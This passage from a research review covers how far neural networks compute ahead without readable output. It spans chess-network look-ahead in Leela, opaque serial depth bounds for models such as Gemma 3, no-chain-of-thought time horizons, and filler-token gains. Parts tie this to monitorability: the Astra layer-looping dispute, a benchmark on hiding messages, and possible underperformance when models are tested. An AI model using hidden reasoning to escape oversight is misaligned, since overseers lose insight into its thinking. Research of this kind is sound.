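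The probe's 92% accuracy shows that information about the third ply is present, but not how the network produced it. The network might have learned to recognise a mating pattern and mark the mating square without computing the moves in between. The puzzles also made a high score possible, because each has one clear line that Leela plays correctly. The patching and head-blocking experiments make it more likely that the network follows consequences from one ply to the next, at least in these positions, but Jenner and colleagues do not claim to know the algorithm.

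### Up to seven plies, depending on the position

Cruz applied these methods to longer lines, using about 2,200 puzzles whose solutions take seven plies. His phrase "seven moves ahead" counts the first move, so the seventh ply is played six plies after the position on the board. The evidence that the network represents the seventh ply was weak. Probes found the move's destination square only slightly more often than in a network with random weights, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

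Cruz found no single mechanism that handles every line in the same way. Evidence of look-ahead to the fifth ply was much stronger in some positions than in others. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, and weakest when the player next moved to the square the opponent had just moved to. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most in lines that ended in mate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines.

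When the fifth ply mattered, head 12 sometimes carried information from that ply's destination to the first ply's destination without going through the third's. In some sets of puzzles, it also carried information from the fifth ply to the third in the same layer. These results are hard to reconcile with a network that works backwards one ply per layer, but they do not establish doubling, which could cover many more than seven plies in 15 layers. Something other than the number of layers probably limits how far the network looks ahead, perhaps its width or the rarity of positions in which longer lines matter.

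Cruz then tested whether the network represents alternative lines. He needed puzzles with two plausible first moves, A and B, each with a clear continuation and separate destination squares, and found only 609 among about four million. Disrupting the information on the square of the third ply in B's line often raised the probability of A, and vice versa. Information about the later part of both lines was therefore available at once and influenced the choice of move.

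That is evidence that the network follows more than one line, but not necessarily that it has a step comparing them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering B's score automatically makes A more likely. Two independent circuits could produce the same effect if each followed a line and scored its first move, and the output picked the move with the higher score.

### Right answers that the network does not play

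Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela favours the right move after an earlier layer but not in its output. A failure of look-ahead does not seem to cause these errors, because the methods of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the unsolved puzzles. Probes identified the third-ply move in up to 79% of the unsolved puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

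The network usually replaced a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quiet one. In 63% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step changed the result. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They adjusted the vectors near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 72% of the lost solutions but made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

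The training target does not explain these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's tree search on the same positions, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had been in the training data, the network would have learned from targets that strongly favoured the correct move.

They also measured how well the network would play if its output came from an earlier layer:

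| Output after | Rating |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| The last layer | 2268 |

More than half of the total gain comes after layer 10. This fits the finding that information about the third ply reaches the first move's square around layer 12. The ratings are less informative about how much look-ahead is complete by a given layer, because the network may store useful information on squares that do not yet affect the move.

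Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a simpler failure in a newer Leela network called BT4. In one position, White could mate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a seemingly unrelated white pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A depth limit can't explain missing a mate in one, so the network must have weighed the mate against other considerations.

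### Several lines are not yet a tree

Lin and colleagues divided BT4's computation into many small features, each meant to represent something specific, such as a square that a rook defends. For each of the network's two preferred moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, although random lists would have overlapped by 0.2%. Removing a feature affected later features for the same move far more than it affected those for the other move.

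This suggests that the network works on candidate moves largely in parallel, as one would expect from its width. But the features would also separate if the network scored each move by rules without looking ahead. The final layer also promotes this separation, since it computes each move's score from that move's starting and destination squares.

The studies of Leela's lines also mostly avoided positions where the opponent has a real choice of replies. Jenner and colleagues removed puzzles where the weak network did not clearly predict the reply, and Cruz required Leela to assign at least 70% probability to the reply in each line of his two-line puzzles. Such positions require little more than path following. Patching the destination squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect when they differed from those of the player's moves, although Cruz's probes could often identify these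 squares.

Lin and colleagues came closer to testing whether the network considers a reply. In the position with the mate on h7, they altered the network's vectors so that the black rook appeared to defend that square. The probability the network gave to capturing with the queen fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as it should if Black could take the queen. But a rule against moving the queen to a defended square would have the same effect. A better test would use positions with several plausible replies, only one of which refutes the move, and change what the network represents about each reply in turn.

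## Language models answering without written reasoning

A chess network has to do all its calculation inside the forward pass, whereas a language model can usually write its steps down. Some researchers study what language models can do without written steps by counting how many operations the architecture allows in sequence. Others make models answer immediately and record which problems they solve.

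### The longest path between two readable outputs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform between two outputs that people can read. For an ordinary language model the readable outputs are tokens, so the chain runs from the text so far to the next token. To find its length, they express the model as a circuit in which each gate performs a simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a function like the exponential to one number. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest such circuit of polynomial size.

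The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Adding four numbers takes two levels of gates, because each gate can add only two numbers.

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add up | Set negatives to zero | Total levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

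The total of nine is an upper bound. The true minimum under the same rules is one, because with a single input the whole network is a piecewise-linear function of one number, and the rules allow any such function as a single gate. The published figures for real models are also upper bounds, and may be far from the minimum, because nobody can search all possible circuits for a large network.

For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The length of the text hardly affects them. For a text of T tokens, the smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, so its maximum of 32,768 tokens adds only 120 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that calculates such bounds automatically, but its results are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

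### Why operations are not reasoning steps

A figure like 4,490 might suggest that the model can think through thousands of steps before it produces a word. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, worked through the same small Gemma model, and their count shows where the operations go. Of its 26 layers, 22 have attention that reaches back only 512 tokens. One of these layers takes 73 levels:

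| Part of the layer | Levels |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values, each a sum over 1,152 numbers | 10 |
| Attention scores, each a sum over 256 products | 9 |
| Scaling and exponential | 2 |
| Weighted average over 512 tokens | 11 |
| Output of attention, a sum over 1,024 numbers | 10 |
| Normalising and adding to the old vector | 3 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |

Sums of products account for 62 of the 73 levels. Together, the 73 levels let each position look something up elsewhere in the text and process the result. In the constructions for path following, this amounts to one lookup.

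The total also depends on what a gate is allowed to compute, even though the network's abilities stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into each value and one gate can combine four of them. By this count, the 26 layers take 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 = 1,922 levels, less than half the earlier bound for the same network.

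DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it includes calculations with many sequential steps that do very little work. Sheffield and colleagues consider this result a flaw in their definition of depth.

The counts are more useful for comparing architectures. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of size d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

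depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, that comes to 8,600. Doubling the vector length raises it to 9,000, while doubling the number of layers instead raises it to 17,200.

### Slow growth, and what loops would change

Depth increases only logarithmically with vector size, so developers can make a model much larger without making it much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years and closely follows the number of layers. No open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

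Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. They want developers to build much deeper networks, so they have a reason to stress this. They also note that many layers in existing models contribute little to the output. To roughly measure the depth a model uses, they read off a prediction after every layer and find the layer where it settles close to the final prediction.

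Depth could grow much faster if a model fed its internal vectors back into its layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer one. If a model loops all its layers k times before each token, its opaque serial depth is k times as large.

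In a latent reasoning method called COCONUT, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps make the longest hidden chain a thousand times as long, which would raise the bound for the largest Gemma 3 model to nearly 12 million. Writing text alongside the vectors does not shorten the chain, because the path through the vectors remains.

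This distinction became a public dispute in September 2026, when reports appeared that OpenAI's new model, Astra, repeats some of its layers. The Information was the first to report this, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied in a post on X on 2 September that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, are "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote this reply, and a Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). In the same post, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in TNW, 2026).

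The post does not give a depth for GPT-4 or explain how OpenAI measures depth. Astral Codex Ten uses guesses of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. GPT-4 may also be the wrong baseline. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

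Doubling the depth would double how far ahead a network can look if it follows one link per layer, but would roughly square that distance if it joins stretches of path in every layer. Pachocki's statement gives a limit on the number of sequential operations but does not describe how Astra uses them.

### Maths problems answered at once

Behavioural tests can be run on models whose architecture is not public. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school competitions. He gave each model ten solved examples and instructed it to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with the word "Answer:" so that the model could not write out any reasoning first.

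To express the results in human time, he had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. He then fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log₂ t))),

where t is the estimated time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to match the model's results. The curve crosses 50% at t = 2^(a/b), which is the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with estimated times between three and four minutes, so its horizon was about 3.5 minutes. For this measurement, the prompt stated each problem five times. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the whole set.

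No students took part, so the 3.5-minute horizon depends on the tested model's own estimates of how long people would take. If every estimate were twice the true time, the real horizon would be 1.75 minutes. The order of the problems is probably more reliable than the times, since success declined smoothly as estimated time and difficulty increased. But the model might also estimate a longer time for a problem because the problem is hard for the model itself, which would make the decline look smoother than it would with measured times.

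Memorisation was a more serious problem in other problem sets. Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of past AIME problems and two other well-known sets correctly without reasoning, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence that the model had memorised the answers, so he left those sets out. He thinks most of his own problems probably appear in the training data too, but usually without the answer next to them.

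### A horizon that doubles about once a year

The June 2026 study *Think Fast* extended the method beyond mathematics. In their summary of it, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. These cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, the use of software tools and questions related to safety, such as reasoning about how to hide a message. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.)

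They used measured human times where these existed, ran small trials for some other benchmarks, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. As a second measure of difficulty, they had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt.

| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
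| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The interval for human time is wide, with the horizon growing by a factor of 1.4 to about 4.5 per year. Within single domains, the doubling time ranged from 246 days, which nearly triples the horizon each year, to 387 days, which nearly doubles it. If the overall trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

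The figures for GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.5 come from studies that used different questions, and Greenblatt's figure is for mathematics only, so GPT-5.5's slightly lower figure does not mean it is worse.

The trend is hard to attribute to deeper networks. At a doubling time of 373 days, the horizon grows about sixtyfold in six years. Over roughly that period, according to Vegesna and Dahal, the number of layers in frontier models stayed near 100. Developers do not publish the layer counts of most closed models, so some growth may have gone unnoticed, but a sixtyfold increase is very unlikely. The improvement must have come mostly from storing more knowledge, holding and processing more information in each layer, or making better use of existing layers.

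Ward and colleagues regard their horizons as lower bounds, since a model trained to reason in text may do badly when a prompt forbids it. Sheffield and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether a model is performing as well as it can. Extensive fine-tuning would help with this, but it might teach the model new abilities. The horizons may also overstate what a single forward pass can do, because some of the 43 benchmarks require long answers or several turns, and each token of an answer is fed back into the network as input, even if the answer contains no explicit reasoning.

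Neither study tested Astra. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's impression that the model can solve hard competition problems without writing anything down. If he is right, its horizon for mathematics is probably well above 3.5 minutes, but his impression, posted on the day Astra was released, is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

### Why meaningless tokens help

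In the same experiments, Greenblatt gave the models extra tokens that contained no information. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the request for an answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots worked about as well, as did 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy text) and stating the problem five times. An improvement of this size corresponds to a horizon about 1.3 times as long.

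Models released before 2024 had shown no such benefit in earlier studies. The first to show a measurable one in Greenblatt's tests was Claude 3 Opus, but many later models still gained nothing. He also tested them on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations:

| Model | Problem stated once | Stated ten times | Followed by counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
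| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Tokens added to the prompt give the model more width but no more depth, so extra depth cannot explain the gains. Width could help because the causal mask lets only positions after the end of the problem attend to all of it, and normally very few tokens come between the problem and the answer. Filler adds hundreds of these positions, where the network can work out different parts of the solution in parallel. Repeating the problem also adds them, and its words may be easier for the network to use than a row of numbers.

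Greenblatt's results could also be explained by the extra tokens helping only with arithmetic. The gains were larger on pure arithmetic than on the competition problems. They also appeared on problems that people find hard for reasons other than arithmetic, but those problems still end in a calculation, where a mistake makes the answer wrong. Greenblatt says he cannot tell from his data whether the tokens help only with arithmetic or more generally.

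Greenblatt describes the effect as a very basic form of metacognition, since the model has to make use of space that contains nothing relevant. The prompt did include a statement that the numbers were there to give the model room to process the problem, which may have helped. Gemini 3 Pro's sharp drop shows that extra positions can also reduce accuracy. To find out which account is right, researchers would have to examine what the network computes at the filler positions, which Greenblatt lists as future work.

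### How early a model represents its own answer

Another way to measure look-ahead is to check whether a model's internal vectors already contain the conclusion while it is still writing out its reasoning. Several earlier studies had found that they do. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, suspected that this depends on the task and compared 12 tasks. They trained small probes to predict the final answer from the vectors at each point in the chain of reasoning. They used two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about these tasks.

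Three of the tasks need many dependent steps. In one, the model counts through a list in writing to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probe identified the answer with over 90% probability right after the last digit, but at earlier digits the probability was near 50%, no better than guessing. In the ring problem from the experiments on globality, the answer likewise appeared only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

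On easier tasks, such as multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the probes sometimes detected signs of the answer near the start of the chain. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret these signs as a rough guess from familiar patterns, because they were imprecise and settled only near the end. This would explain why earlier studies, which mostly covered a single kind of task, came to different conclusions.

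The probes measure what the models represent when they can write out their reasoning, which may be less than they could work out without writing. With one digit left to count, the model needs only to check that digit and combine the result with the total so far. A single pass can surely do that, yet the probe did not find the answer. A model that is about to write the next step gains nothing by computing it early. Leela's network cannot write intermediate steps, so training rewards it for representing the third ply before it moves. A probe can also miss information in a form it has not learned to decode.

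### Minutes of human time and steps of look-ahead

A horizon of three minutes therefore does not translate into a number of sequential steps. People spend those minutes on different kinds of work, some of which requires no sequential steps from a network. Three of Greenblatt's problems, which Claude Opus 4.5 had estimated would take a person three to four minutes, illustrate this.

The first problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the one after that has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. A student has to find this argument, but a model may just recall that eight objects can be paired in 105 ways. Opus 4.5 answered correctly.

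The second problem is about a trapezoid with legs of 30, diagonals of 40 and a longer base of 50. Anyone who recognises these lengths as the sides of a right-angled triangle can immediately calculate the height, 30 × 40 / 50 = 24, and soon find the area, 768. Someone who doesn't notice the triangle has to set up equations. The model got this problem right too, but its answer doesn't show which method it used.

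The third problem is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. There are only 90 three-digit palindromes, and a wide network could in principle test them all at once, whereas a person would have to go through them one by one or find a rule. But a model hasn't necessarily learned to test them in parallel, and Opus 4.5 got the problem wrong.

The token horizon has the same weakness. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 reasoning tokens. If each of those tokens had required a full pass of sequential work, a single pass of similar depth could not replace them. So either most of the tokens were unnecessary for reaching the answer, or GPT-5.5 found it by a shorter route.

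Greenblatt's arithmetic problems come closer to measuring sequential steps. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. It has six operations, and five of them have to follow one another, because each needs the result of the one before. Only 77 − −56 can run in parallel with the others. Opus 4.5 solved 60% of such problems when the prompt repeated them ten times. Even here, the number of operations is not the number of steps inside the network, since multiplying two-digit numbers takes several smaller steps, and an error in one digit looks the same as running out of layers.

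Star graphs avoid most of these difficulties because the names are random and every step is a simple lookup. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on star graphs of up to seven steps. Most people could probably trace seven links through a short list in less than three minutes, so even a model that solves half of all three-minute problems might fail a three-minute problem made up entirely of dependent lookups.
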